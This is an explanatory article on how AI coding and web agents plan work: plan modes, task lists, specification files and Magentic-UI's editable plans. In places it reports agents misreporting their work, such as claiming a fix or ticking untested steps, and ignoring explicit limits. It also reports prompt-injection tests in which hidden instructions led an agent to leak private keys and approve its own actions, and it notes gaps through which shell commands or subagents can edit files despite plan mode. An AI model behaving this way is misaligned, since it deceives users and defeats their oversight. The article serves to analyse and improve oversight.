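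### What people do at the two kinds of prompt

When Anthropic announced the new default, it reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its permission requests. It took the difference as a sign that people approve permission requests by habit and look more carefully at other dialogs. The figures come from use of the product, so they cover far more varied work than a laboratory study could.

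The rejection rates for plans and permission requests are weaker evidence about users' attention than the thirteenfold difference between them suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests concern routine commands, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many decisions, and a single bad one is enough reason to reject it. People who turn on plan mode have also shown that they want a say in the design. A high rejection rate could therefore reflect attentive users, but it could also reflect poor plans.

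In the current dialog, users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, whether they want one more test or think the whole approach is wrong. Someone who sends back two versions of a plan and approves the third adds two rejections and one approval for a single job. A 39% rejection rate means about 64 rejections for every 100 approvals, which could come from a minority of users who revise repeatedly. Users who disagree with a plan can also fix it in a text editor before approving it, and this may not count as a rejection.

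Anthropic didn't report the reasons for the rejections, how long people looked at the plans they approved, or whether the agent's later work matched those plans. An approval therefore doesn't show how carefully someone read the plan.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of their permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% caught the command, while auto mode blocked it in 89% of cases. The experiment didn't test plans, so it can't show whether people would have noticed the same command as a step in a plan.

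Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work, so the classifier may not have caused the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that "manually approve edits" is the safer option when approving a plan. It gives users more chances to catch a departure from the plan, but those who face dozens of prompts just after approving it may stop reading them.

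### Where other tools place the limit

Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, has a plan mode that looks much like Claude Code's. The user can enter it with `/plan` or Shift+Tab, and the agent can also enter it on its own. A preview lets the user approve the plan, request changes or comment on particular lines. Until the user approves, the agent's edit tools can change only the plan file, and the harness rejects other edits even if the user has chosen a setting that approves everything.

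Grok Build enforces plan mode more strictly than Claude Code. A Claude Code user who makes bypass mode available in a terminal loses the block on edits during planning. Grok Build keeps the block, and its always-approve setting doesn't skip the plan review either. xAI treats asking for a plan first and choosing how often to be asked for approval as separate decisions, which seems closer to what someone means by switching on plan mode.

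xAI states that the block on edits has two gaps. Shell commands follow the ordinary permission mode, so a command can still write to a file by redirecting its output there. Subagents inherit the permission mode but not the block, so a subagent could change a file that the main agent cannot.

A harness can also withhold write tools during planning. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, leaves planning to a separate agent that has no write tools. Its developers had earlier switched a single agent between modes, but dropped that design. A mode switch has to work correctly everywhere planning can start or stop, and in Claude Code that includes a keyboard shortcut, a command, a starting option, an approval dialog and a tool that the model can call. A separate planner can't regain write tools by mistake because it never has them. The drawback is that the agent that does the work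 hasn't read what the planner read, so it depends on what the plan contains.

In early 2026, Google's Gemini CLI added a plan mode that kept a single agent but limited it to using read-only tools and writing its own plan files. This restriction is easy to enforce because the harness only has to check the tool's name and, for plan files, the file's location. But it can also hinder planning. The quickest way to find out how the rate-limited service behaves may be to run its tests, and the harness can't determine from the command alone whether the code it runs is harmless.

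In all these designs, giving the agent a shell lets it explore more but makes it less certain that planning will be read-only. An agent without a shell plans from the text of the code and can miss what happens when the code runs. If it has a shell, removing the edit tool isn't enough, because shell commands can also change files. Keeping the agent read-only then depends on a prompt, a reviewing model or the user's patience in checking commands.

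### A plain file instead of a mode

Ronacher's own method needs no special mode. He asks the agent to write its questions into a Markdown file, answers them in his editor, and goes back and forth until he is reasonably happy with the result. The file then serves as the handover to the work. He notes that Pi, another coding agent he uses, has no plan mode, and that the makers of a third, Amp, were removing theirs in December 2025.

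He argues that if plan mode was, when he looked, a fairly short prompt with some interface around it, a user could get similar behaviour by asking for it. In his limited testing, he saw little difference between how the agent used its tools in plan mode and in ordinary work. The one part he couldn't reproduce was the approval dialog, which appears only when the agent calls the tool that ends planning.

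He also objected that Claude Code put the plan in a hidden folder, when he wanted a file he could see, check and edit before anything happened. He would rather ask the agent in plain language to plan with him than switch the program into a different mode. According to the current documentation, users can edit the plan directly and choose its folder. This addresses much of his complaint about the file, but not his doubt about whether an interface should have a mode for something people can simply ask for.

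Ronacher's method may well produce plans as good as Claude Code's or better. Answering the agent's questions in writing makes the user think about the job, which approving a finished plan does not require. Neither Ronacher nor Anthropic has published a comparison of the resulting code, so the choice between the two methods is a matter of preference.

An enforced block on editing is useful before the user has agreed to a plan, because a request to wait works only as long as the model follows it. Qu and colleagues found that models don't always follow such requests, even when the limits are explicit. Ronacher doesn't report an agent editing while he was still planning, and an early edit is a small nuisance for someone who watches the agent and uses version control. The block is more useful to someone who leaves the agent to explore alone, or whose instructions to wait are far back in a long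 conversation.

How much plan mode adds to planning in conversation depends on the mode the user would otherwise be in. In Manual mode, the harness asks before each edit, so a user who plans in conversation can still refuse. In auto mode, the classifier receives a request such as "don't change anything yet", but it can't block edits inside the project folder because they aren't sent to it. Now that auto mode is the default, users who rely on conversation alone have lost Manual mode's safeguard against early edits, which plan mode restores. Users can also easily combine the two methods by switching on plan mode to block edits and working through the questions and answers in the plan file.

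## Task lists that the agent updates while it works

While it works, a coding agent may also keep a task list on screen and tick off its steps. This list is separate from the plan the person approved. In Codex, the approved plan is text in the agent's reply, while the list comes from a tool called `update_plan`, which returns an error if the model calls it in plan mode. The agent therefore writes the list after plan mode ends, and may word or divide the steps differently, or leave out a limit such as the line about `billing`.

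### What an entry contains

Claude Code's older tool for the list, `TodoWrite`, replaces the whole list with every call. Since version 2.1.142, Claude Code has used four smaller tools instead: `TaskCreate` adds an entry, `TaskUpdate` changes one, and `TaskList` and `TaskGet` let the model read entries. Codex's `update_plan` works like `TodoWrite`.

| | `TodoWrite` | `TaskCreate` and `TaskUpdate` | `update_plan` |
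|---|---|---|---|
| One call changes | The whole list | One entry | The whole list |
| Text of an entry | The task, and a label to show while it is under way | A subject, a description and an optional label | One step |
| Statuses | Pending, in progress, completed | The same three, and "deleted" to remove an entry | Pending, in progress, completed |
| Other fields | None | An owner, links to tasks that must wait for each other, and free-form metadata | An optional explanation of the update |

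In both products, the agent sets the statuses. Anthropic says that Claude marks a task completed when it finishes successfully, but Claude decides whether it did. Claude Code corrects some misnamed fields before it runs a call, such as `task_id` where the tool expects `taskId`. Anthropic's guide to the tools doesn't describe a similar check on whether the work was done.

Codex relies on instructions too. OpenAI's *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, the change that introduced the tool, added instructions for the model to begin with a short list of one-sentence steps, keep exactly one in progress until everything was done, and call the tool again after finishing each step. If the plan changed, the model was to send the revised steps with an explanation.

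The code that receives these calls does very little. A 2025 version is preserved in *plan_tool.rs*, a file in AGCodex, which is a coding agent built from Codex's open source code. The function passes the list on for display and returns the fixed text "Plan updated" to the model. It rejects calls it can't parse, but it doesn't check that only one step is in progress. A programmer's comment above the function begins, "This function doesn't do anything useful." According to the comment, the input is useful because other programs can read and display it, but the tool does nothing for the model except force it to come up with a plan and write it down. The programmer left open how that affects performance.

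### A tick without a test

Suppose the agent has nearly finished the rate limiter. It has written a file with two tests, one for a key below the limit and one for a key above it, but it hasn't run them. It marks the testing step completed and moves on to the documentation. The first version of Codex's display would have shown this:

```
plan
progress [████████████████░░░░] 4/5
 1. [✓] Find the key check
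 2. [✓] Count requests per key
 3. [✓] Refuse requests over the limit
 4. [✓] Test a key below and above the limit
 5. [▶] Describe the limit in the API guide
```

OpenAI's code drew the bar by dividing the number of entries marked "completed" by the total number of entries. If four of five entries were completed, it filled 16 of the bar's 20 cells.

Now suppose that in another run the agent did run both tests, and they passed. Its call to `update_plan` would contain the same five steps with the same five statuses. The display depends only on that call, so the two screens would be identical. Redesigning the icons or the bar couldn't distinguish the two runs, because the difference is in the record of commands, where one run has a test command and the other doesn't. The developer can scroll up and look for it, or a program other than the agent can check.

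Some of OpenAI's instructions could make a tick less informative. A later prompt, in *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, allowed the model to mark all the steps as completed together if it had done them in a single pass. The person then sees no progress for most of the job, until every step is ticked at once.

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends telling the model to mark every item as done, blocked or cancelled before it finishes, but the `update_plan` code in AGCodex has no status for blocked or cancelled. If the tests need a database that the developer's machine doesn't have, the agent can drop the fourth entry, reword it to mention the problem, or mark it completed. An agent that follows the guide will also give the reason in words, which helps a developer who reads more than the list.

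Under the same guide, the model should commit to tests only if it will do them now, and otherwise list them as optional next steps outside the plan. This should reduce the number of promises the agent breaks, but it also means that a plan can be marked complete without including any tests. Claude Code's list can also shrink. In September 2025, Anthropic described entries as being removed once all the tasks in a group were complete, whereas Claude can now delete any entry it no longer needs. If it deletes the testing step, a display that counts completed tasks will show them all as done once the remaining ones are finished, even if no tests were run.

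No published study appears to measure how often agents tick off steps they haven't finished. In Qu and colleagues' login-check run, the agent wrongly reported a problem as fixed, but it did so in its report to the user, not in a task list, and one run can't give a rate. Researchers could estimate the rate by comparing each tick with the commands and edits that came before it, across a large set of runs.

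### Tying a tick to evidence

In Claude Code, the agent marks a step as completed through a tool call, which a hook can inspect and block. A developer could write a hook that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to set a status to "completed" and blocks the change if they fail. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes hooks in OpenDev that can block a call or alter its contents. In principle, a hook that alters calls could change "completed" back to "in progress".

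The hook has to identify the step being updated. A `TaskUpdate` call that only changes a status contains the task's ID and new status but not its wording, so the hook must look up the wording elsewhere or run the same tests for every step. With `TodoWrite`, the hook would have to compare the new list with the previous one to find the newly ticked item.

Running the same tests every time is simpler, but it works badly if the agent writes the tests first. The test for a key above the limit will fail until the agent has built the refusal in step 3, so the hook would block the agent from closing steps 1 and 2, even though they may be finished. A better rule would attach a specific check to each step, which the developer would have to choose before the work starts. For the testing step, the hook could require that the test command has succeeded since the last edit to the code. The step of finding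 the key check has no obvious test, so the hook would probably have to rely on the agent's word that it is done.

The evidence also has to come from somewhere other than the agent. Claude Code's metadata field could hold a note that the tests passed, but the agent fills in that field too, so the note would be another claim by the agent. The harness is a better source because it ran the test command and received the result.

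Even a tick backed by a real test result can mislead. If the tests start a single copy of the service, the in-memory counter will pass them even though it fails across the four copies in live use. The hook would have confirmed only that the tests passed, not that the service meets the specification. The agent could also leave the step open and still write in its final message that the job is done, though the developer would then at least have an unticked entry to ask about.

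### Memory for the model

A list can remind the model of where it is in a long job. In the AGCodex code, the reply "Plan updated" contains none of the steps, so the model sees its list again only because its earlier call stays in the conversation. Each call repeats every entry, which puts a complete, recent copy near the end of the prompt. A `TaskUpdate` call, by contrast, contains only one change, and Claude can use `TaskList` to get the rest. Some harnesses also add reminders to the prompt during the job.

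The list is most useful as memory when the harness compacts a long conversation and the earlier calls disappear. Vaughan, a blogger who follows Codex closely, says in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026) that Codex keeps the plan separately and gives the model a summary of it after compaction. That may be true of recent versions, but it needs better evidence. The AGCodex function keeps no such copy for the model and would reject the calls in Vaughan's example, which mark a single numbered step as "done".

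Both companies have since stopped giving the list to every model by default. OpenAI's *Enable plan tool by default (#5384)* switched `update_plan` on in October 2025. *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the tool became optional in the version released on 1 September 2026. Claude Code provides its task tools by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says that newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list", and advises developers to turn the tools on only if their own application reads the calls, to log them or to show progress. This advice resembles the old comment in the Codex code, which also described the list as useful because of what other programs do with it.

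These decisions suggest that current models don't depend on a list, but they don't measure whether that is true. Anthropic's guide gives no figures, and Vaughan attributes OpenAI's change mostly to clutter. Developers who had connected Codex to an outside task tracker, such as Jira or Linear, found that the model updated one list, the other, or both, until the two no longer matched. In unattended runs, the agent used tool calls on a list that nobody was reading.

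OpenAI's guide also advises developers to remove any request for an upfront plan or for status updates during the work, because these can make the model stop before it has finished. The warning applies to messages to the user, and the guide still recommends `update_plan` for to-do items. No one appears to have published a comparison of the same tasks with and without a list, although running one would only require changing one setting in each product.

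### Progress for the person, and a way to redirect the work

The list gives the person a short summary of a long run. If the steps are specific, it can also reveal a misunderstanding early. A developer who knows about the four copies and sees "Count each key's requests in memory" in progress can object before the agent builds the rest on top of it. If the step said only "Count requests per key", the developer would not see the problem.

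Users can't object to an entry by changing it, though. Codex sends the list to programs such as its VS Code extension through an event that OpenAI's *codex-app-server* (2025) added that November. The overview of requests in OpenAI's *Codex App Server* includes none for sending back an edited list. Anthropic's guide likewise describes only Claude writing to the list, but Claude may turn several items in a user's message into entries or organise a list at the user's request.

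The Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to the programs that display them, such as code editors, requires the agent to send its complete task list with every update and the program to replace its copy. If an editor let someone delete a step on screen and nobody told the agent, the step would return with the next update.

The developer can send Codex a message in the middle of a turn, and Codex adds it to the work in progress. For example, the developer can type "the service runs as four copies, so keep the counts in a shared store". The message takes priority over the agent's earlier list, but the agent may still misunderstand it or return to the old design. The agent may also follow the correction but forget to reword the step, so that the list describes a counter in memory while the code uses a shared store.

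OpenAI also provides a request to interrupt the turn. Interrupting works without the model having to interpret a correction, but it stops the whole job even if the developer objected to only one step.

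## Specifications and plan files kept with the code

Some tools write the plan into files that stay in the project after the job is done. Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, puts its planning documents in a folder inside the project, whereas Claude Code keeps its plan file outside the project by default. Kiro's guides advise developers to commit these documents, which means saving them in the project's shared version history. A colleague, or an agent in a later session, can then read what somebody intended months earlier.

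### From a request to a list of tasks

In the process that Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* sets out, the developer types a request and the agent expands it into `requirements.md`. This file contains user stories and the behaviour each one calls for, in a fixed sentence pattern. For the rate-limiting job, one requirement might be:

```
WHEN a key has had 100 successful responses in the current clock minute
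THE SYSTEM SHALL answer its further requests in that minute with status code 429
```

The developer corrects the requirements and confirms them. The agent then writes `design.md`, which covers the architecture, data models, error handling and testing strategy. If the design keeps a counter in the server's memory, the developer can object at this point. Once the developer confirms the design, the agent writes `tasks.md`, and the developer reviews the tasks and starts them. These approvals are informal. According to Kiro's *Using specifications for complex work*, the developer can type something like "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on.

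Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, adds similar stages to whichever coding agent the developer already uses. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes three commands. With `/specify`, the developer explains what to build and why, and the agent writes a specification. With `/plan`, the developer gives technical direction, and the agent writes a detailed plan. With `/tasks`, the agent breaks the specification and plan into tasks. The developer also keeps a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change.

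| | Kiro | Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Optional "steering" files | `constitution.md` |
| What to build | `requirements.md` | `spec.md` |
| How to build it | `design.md` | `plan.md` and supporting files |
| Steps | `tasks.md` | `tasks.md` |
| How the developer moves on | Confirms the document in the chat | Runs the next command |

Kiro also lets developers skip the confirmations. With its Quick Spec option, described in Kiro's *Feature Specs*, the agent asks its questions at the start and then writes all three documents without stopping.

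Most of this text only steers the agent, but Kiro also uses the task list to control the order in which tasks start, one of the four things a harness can fix. Kiro's *Specs* explains that when the developer runs all the tasks, Kiro works out which ones depend on others, runs independent tasks at the same time and holds back the rest. This ordering doesn't control what the agent does within a task, and according to the guide, developers will probably still need to review and test code after the list shows "Task completed".

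### From a sentence to a test

The editor can also link a requirement to a test. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* follows one through a small traffic light simulator:

1. Requirement 2.3 rules out two directions being green at the same time.
2. The agent restates this as a property, a rule that must hold for every input. Whatever sequence of operations the simulator receives, at most one direction is green at any moment.
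3. Task 3.1 is to write a test for that property.
4. The test, `test_safety_invariant_at_most_one_green`, applies a sequence of operations and counts the green lights after each one.

This test uses Hypothesis, a Python testing library, to generate 100 random sequences of actions, such as turning the north light red and then switching off emergency mode. An ordinary test checks one example that somebody thought of. If any sequence produces two green lights, the test fails, and Hypothesis looks for a simpler sequence that causes the same failure.

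Suppose the agent's code shows two green lights after an emergency. The agent and the developer can both read requirement 2.3 and still believe that the code complies. The test runs the code, so it can fail even if the agent has reported success. It also checks the result however the agent produced it, so nobody has to match edits to steps of the plan.

In the rate-limiting plan, line 2 resets the counts to zero every minute but doesn't specify when a minute begins. If the server started at 30 seconds past the minute, a key could make 100 requests at 12:00:20 and 100 more at 12:00:40, and all 200 would succeed within one clock minute. The two tests in line 4, one below the limit and one above it, could easily miss this. A test that varied the request times could catch the problem, especially if it lowered the limit to two or three so that short random sequences would reach it.

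Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* gives a real example. The agent had written code to store and retrieve API keys for a chat application, and a test that stored a key and then retrieved it failed on its 75th random input. The failure came from mishandling JavaScript's prototypes, the objects from which other objects inherit. According to the article, a code review would probably have missed the mistake. Because the vendor chose this success to publish, it shows that such tests can catch a subtle fault but not how often they do.

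A plan for fixing a bug can contain a claim that a test could refute. In Kiro's *Bug fix paradox*, a program crashes when it deletes a certain value from a tree of numbers. The agent first shows the developer the conditions for the crash and its hypothesis about the cause. It then runs tests on the unrepaired code. The tests should fail with one particular error. If they pass or fail differently, the hypothesis is wrong, and the agent has to analyse the bug again before writing a fix.

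When a test fails, Kiro's agent may repair the code itself or ask the developer whether the fault lies in the code, the requirement or the test. The agent has usually written all three, so a single misunderstanding can affect them all and let the test pass. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* acknowledges that a property that is too weak will pass even when the behaviour is wrong.

Developers can also finish a job without running these tests, which are optional by default. According to Kiro's *Best practices*, the "Run all Tasks" button runs only tasks marked as required. A developer who clicks it without changing that setting would apparently get the code without the property test. To make a requirement binding, the developer has to mark its test as required and keep the code from going live if the test fails.

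GitHub uses the word "executable" more loosely. It promises that with *Spec Kit*, specifications "become executable", meaning that an agent generates working code from them. A model still has to interpret the specification, and the text provides no way to detect a misreading.

### Plan files in public repositories

In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched the GitHub repositories of 36,710 established software projects for plans that developers had committed. On 14 May 2026, they looked for Markdown files in the folders `.claude/plans`, `.cursor/plans` and `.gemini/plans`. They found 85 files in 10 repositories, or about one repository in 3,700. Cursor's folder held 72 of the files, Claude Code's held 13 and Gemini's held none.

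Salesforce's repository of extensions for the VS Code editor contained 66 of the files. One developer had contributed 64 of those and three more in a second Salesforce repository, so the results largely describe one person's habits.

The plans averaged 178 lines, far longer than the five-line example. The researchers sorted their sections by content. The commonest kinds were:

- implementation steps, in 54 files;
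- the files and locations to inspect or change, in 46;
- testing and validation, in 40.

Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan without all three is probably underspecified. Many of these plans fall short of that standard, since fewer than half had a section on testing, although a plan without one can still mention a test among its steps. Only 21 files had a section on design constraints and decisions, where a line such as "leave the `billing` folder alone" would naturally go.

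The search was precise but narrow. It missed plans in the folders where Kiro and Spec Kit put their specifications, in general folders such as `docs`, in the text of issues and pull requests, and on developers' own machines. It covered only each project's default branch and missed files deleted before the scan. The count therefore shows how rarely developers commit plans to three particular folders, but it is weak evidence of how many developers plan.

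Only seven of the 85 files were revised after the commit that added them. Abubakar and colleagues conclude that most are "ephemeral task records" rather than documents that people maintain. This is reasonable, because a team that treated a plan as a standing agreement would have to amend it when the work departed from it or the code later changed.

A plan with a single commit may still have been revised, though, because a developer could have gone through several drafts with the agent and committed only the last. Cursor introduced its plan mode in October 2025, so many of the files were also only a few months old and may not have needed an update yet. The commit history shows only that people seldom changed these plans once they were in the repository.

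### How developers draft and reuse plans

Interviews can show how plans were drafted, which may not be visible in a repository. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers drafted plans with the agent and challenged its choices with questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" If the agent still misunderstood, one developer would write the crucial code and add it to the conversation as an example.

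They did this partly because agents made inconsistent decisions. One developer described an agent that made an important technical choice, forgot it hours later and chose differently elsewhere in the project. He responded with a chain of documents that went from product requirements to a technical specification, an implementation plan and finally tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

This early effort affected how they later checked the work. Several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and reviewed it in place of much of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that this assumes the agent followed the plan. Even a carefully drafted plan isn't evidence of that, because it was approved before the work began.

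Others relied on passing tests. One said that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, they could treat the source code as a black box and let the agent regenerate it whenever requirements changed. Tests are a better basis for trust than the plan because they check the finished code, but people then have to read the tests carefully instead of the code. Another developer rejected such shortcuts for serious work and read every line.

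In a later study, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about who should do each part of the job. The table gives answers from those who used coding agents at least monthly, and 163 to 171 of them answered each question. The "person" and "agent" categories include people who answered "mainly" one or the other.

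| Part of the job | Person | About equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and critiquing ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Splitting the work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing, and checking with tests and similar tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |

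The respondents came through personal networks and LinkedIn groups, and most worked in Germany, so the order of the results matters more than the exact percentages. They were willing to share the drafting with the agent, and many would let it divide the work into tasks. Most wanted a person to decide what success means and what would prove it. Kiro's agent also drafts the requirements and properties that set out those decisions, so developers who share this view should review those parts most closely.

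Ververs and colleagues also studied what four prominent developers wrote about their methods in 2025. One of them, Peter Steinberger, would have an agent write a specification for a tricky feature, give the file to a second model to criticize, and paste the useful suggestions back. Mitchell Hashimoto asked for a plan and no code because his request was vague and he wanted to review the approach before the agent did a lot of work. A survey respondent described keeping a project's goals and overall structure in Markdown files that were "accessible at any time", before handing small tasks to other agents. In these cases the plan is a working document passed between models or from planning to coding, and a developer could use it this way but commit the file only once or never.

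### An early trial of the tools

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025 and reported the results in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025). When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She then gave Spec Kit a medium-sized feature that built on an existing dashboard. The tool produced so many repetitive files that she never finished the implementation, and she thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time the documents took.

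The agents also used the documents unreliably. During planning, Spec Kit's research step produced notes about existing classes. The agent later mistook the notes for a specification of new classes and generated duplicates of them all. At other times it followed instructions too eagerly, including one of the articles in the constitution. Both faults can occur when a model has to work out from prose which sentences describe the current code, which set a goal and how far a general principle applies, and a longer specification contains more sentences to misjudge.

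One person ran this short trial on early versions, with no comparison group, and she noted that the tools were changing fast. Models have also improved a great deal since. The trial is good evidence that these failures happened, but poor evidence of how common they are now. Kiro's current guide no longer recommends the full process for every bug, and suggests fixing typos and simple errors quickly in the chat.

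### Cheaper corrections, lasting intent and drift

Advocates of specifications argue that mistakes are easier to correct in a specification than in code. Yanchuleff, in *From chat to specs*, describes assistants that start coding too early, so the developer has to keep interrupting with "actually, I meant..." Changing one line of `design.md` to put the request counts in a shared store takes seconds, but making that change after the agent has written the counter and its tests means redoing work. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed planned up front for this reason.

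The saving depends on somebody noticing the mistake in the document, and reading takes time. Böckeler wrote that she would rather review code than all those Markdown files. Her objection is strongest for small changes, where the documents can be longer than the code. An hour of reading is easier to justify on a large feature, where a wrong assumption in the design could spoil days of work. Amazon seems to accept that some customers don't find the reading worth their time, since it recommends Quick Spec to people who rarely edit the requirements or design. They still get the files, but without the pause in which they could easily have corrected a mistake early.

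The other argument is that specifications preserve intent. A Kiro article claims that writing requirements down makes them "long-lived, durable, and official", so they don't get lost as the developer adds more. A file survives compaction, unlike a chat message. In Kiro, a developer can type `#spec` in a new chat to put all three documents back into the prompt.

A lasting document can also become wrong. Böckeler distinguishes tools that use a specification for one task from those that keep updating it for as long as the feature exists. GitHub describes Spec Kit's specifications as living documents, but she found that the tool created a new branch (a separate line of development) for each one. This suggested to her that a specification lasts only as long as the change it describes.

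Kiro's guide calls specifications a history that will help future developers, but warns that the finished code may differ slightly from the design. When a change starts in the documents, the developer can keep the files consistent by editing `requirements.md`, asking the agent to update the design, and clicking "Sync Files" to create matching tasks. If someone changes the code directly, the developer has to remember to ask the agent whether the code still meets the requirements.

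Böckeler also tried a test version of a Tessl tool that takes a more radical approach to drift. People edit only the specification, and the tool generates a code file marked "do not edit". She got different code from the same specification on different runs, and had to make the specification more and more detailed to get repeatable results. Writing at that level of detail is close to programming, but in a language that is easier to misread.

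A test can catch some drift without any of this. Suppose that a year later someone raises the rate limit to 200 in the code and forgets to update `requirements.md`. An agent that reads the old requirement during another job might change the limit back to 100. If the project still runs the test that sends 101 requests and expects the last one to fail, that test will fail on the day the limit is raised, and somebody will have to decide which number is right. No test checks the explanations in `design.md`, so if the team replaces the shared store and leaves the old description in place, the next reader will find out only by comparing it with the code.

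## Editable plans for web and research agents: Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Unlike a coding agent, which can read a project before it plans a change, a web agent often has to plan before it has seen the pages it will use. Its plans therefore contain more guesses, and the person has more reason to change them. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft built around such changes. The person and a team of agents first agree on a plan, then carry it out in a browser that both can control.

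The lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and assigns the work. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs short programs, and FileSurfer finds and converts files. The Orchestrator can also give a step to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

If a request is too vague, the Orchestrator asks a question. Otherwise it writes a list of steps, each with a title, details in ordinary language and the name of the agent that should do it. The user can reword, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe a change in a message. The Orchestrator updates the plan after these changes, and this repeats until the user presses "Accept" or types something similar. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as Python programs, which would allow more complicated plans but be harder for users to understand. The format they chose has no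 branches or parallel steps.

### From a request to a file of papers

Their worked example is a request for a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) of the latest papers on computer use from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. Magentic-UI proposes two steps:

1. WebSurfer: find the latest papers by searching the site for "computer-use", and gather the details of each.
2. Coder: create a CSV file with each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link.

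The plan doesn't specify how many papers to collect or how recent they should be. A user who wants only last month's papers can type that into step 1 before accepting the plan.

After that, the software sets a counter to step 1 and starts a loop. In each round, a language model fills in a form called the progress ledger, which records whether the plan needs to change, whether the current step is complete, which agent to instruct next, and what to tell it. If the plan needs to change, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. If the step is complete, the counter advances by one. When the counter passes the last step, the Orchestrator writes its final answer.

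Suppose WebSurfer has gathered the first page of search results and returned a list of its actions and a screenshot. The model filling in the ledger may then mark step 1 complete or send WebSurfer to the second page, and the plan allows either. Coder later builds the file from whatever WebSurfer found. The code ensures that step 2 can't become the current step until the model has marked step 1 complete, but it doesn't ensure that step 1 found the right papers.

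| Question | What the code fixes | What a model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Can work start? | The user must accept the plan | Whether the request is clear enough to plan |
| Which step is current? | One step at a time, in the listed order | Whether the step is complete |
| What happens during a step? | Nothing specific to that step | What its words mean, which actions it needs and which agent acts |
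| Can the plan change? | The user must approve the new plan | Whether it needs to change |
| Does an action need approval? | Some kinds always do and some never do | The kinds in between |

In the rate-limiting job, enforcing the order of steps was hard because the harness would have to match each tool call to a line of the plan. Magentic-UI avoids this problem by counting every action as part of the current step, but this means the order constrains the agent less than it seems to. WebSurfer can take several actions in response to one instruction and work around errors without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw an agent do more during a step than the step's description called for. The screen groups all these actions under the step, whether or not they belong there.

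A separate check, the action guard, deals with risk. The developers labelled each type of action by whether it could be irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, scrolling never does, and clicking a button sometimes does. For actions like clicking, a second model decides whether approval is needed, with instructions to involve the user when unsure. These instructions cover harm and reversibility but not the plan, so the guard, like Claude Code's classifier, can stop a form submission that the accepted plan includes and allow an unplanned but harmless search. The user can also list websites the agent may visit without asking, but this list is a setting separate from the plan.

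### Tests with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a person's help improves Magentic-UI's results by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing, reading files and running code. The simulated user commented on plans and helped when the agents got stuck. If Magentic-UI gave no final answer, the simulated user gave one.

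The agents ran on GPT-4o and answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on their own. They answered 42.6% correctly when a stronger model, o4-mini, played the user, and 51.9% when GPT-4o played the user with access to a human-written plan for solving each question.

This last result suggests that someone who knows how to do a task can help a lot, but it doesn't isolate the value of editing a plan. Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10% of these tasks, yet took its final answer from the simulated user in 18%. Answers taken straight from the user could therefore account for much of the 21.6-percentage-point gain. A test in which the user only commented on plans would separate the two effects.

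Mozannar and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. That seems too generous for the best result, since few people who ask a question already have a written method for answering it. The tests date from April and May 2025, and current models would need less help with many of these questions.

Working alone, Magentic-UI wrote short plans, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks. Such plans are quick to review but leave most decisions to the agents. On the fourth benchmark, a set of web puzzles called WebGames, it replanned in 52.9% of tasks, about as often as it failed. Each puzzle displays a password once it is solved, so a missing password shows that the task is unfinished. GAIA gives no such signal, so the agents have to judge whether they are done.

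Approving new plans also gives the user some protection against hostile websites. The researchers tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none succeeded against the default settings. In many cases, the agent proposed a new plan and waited for approval. This protection depends on a model recognising that something is wrong. If the agent obeys a hidden instruction during the current step, it doesn't produce a new plan for the user to reject, though the action guard and the sandbox can still stop it.

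When the researchers switched off the protections in an experimental version, hidden instructions led the agent to leak private keys, and to log into Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions. An approval requirement therefore binds the agent only if the agent can't access the approval control.

### Whether people notice what went wrong

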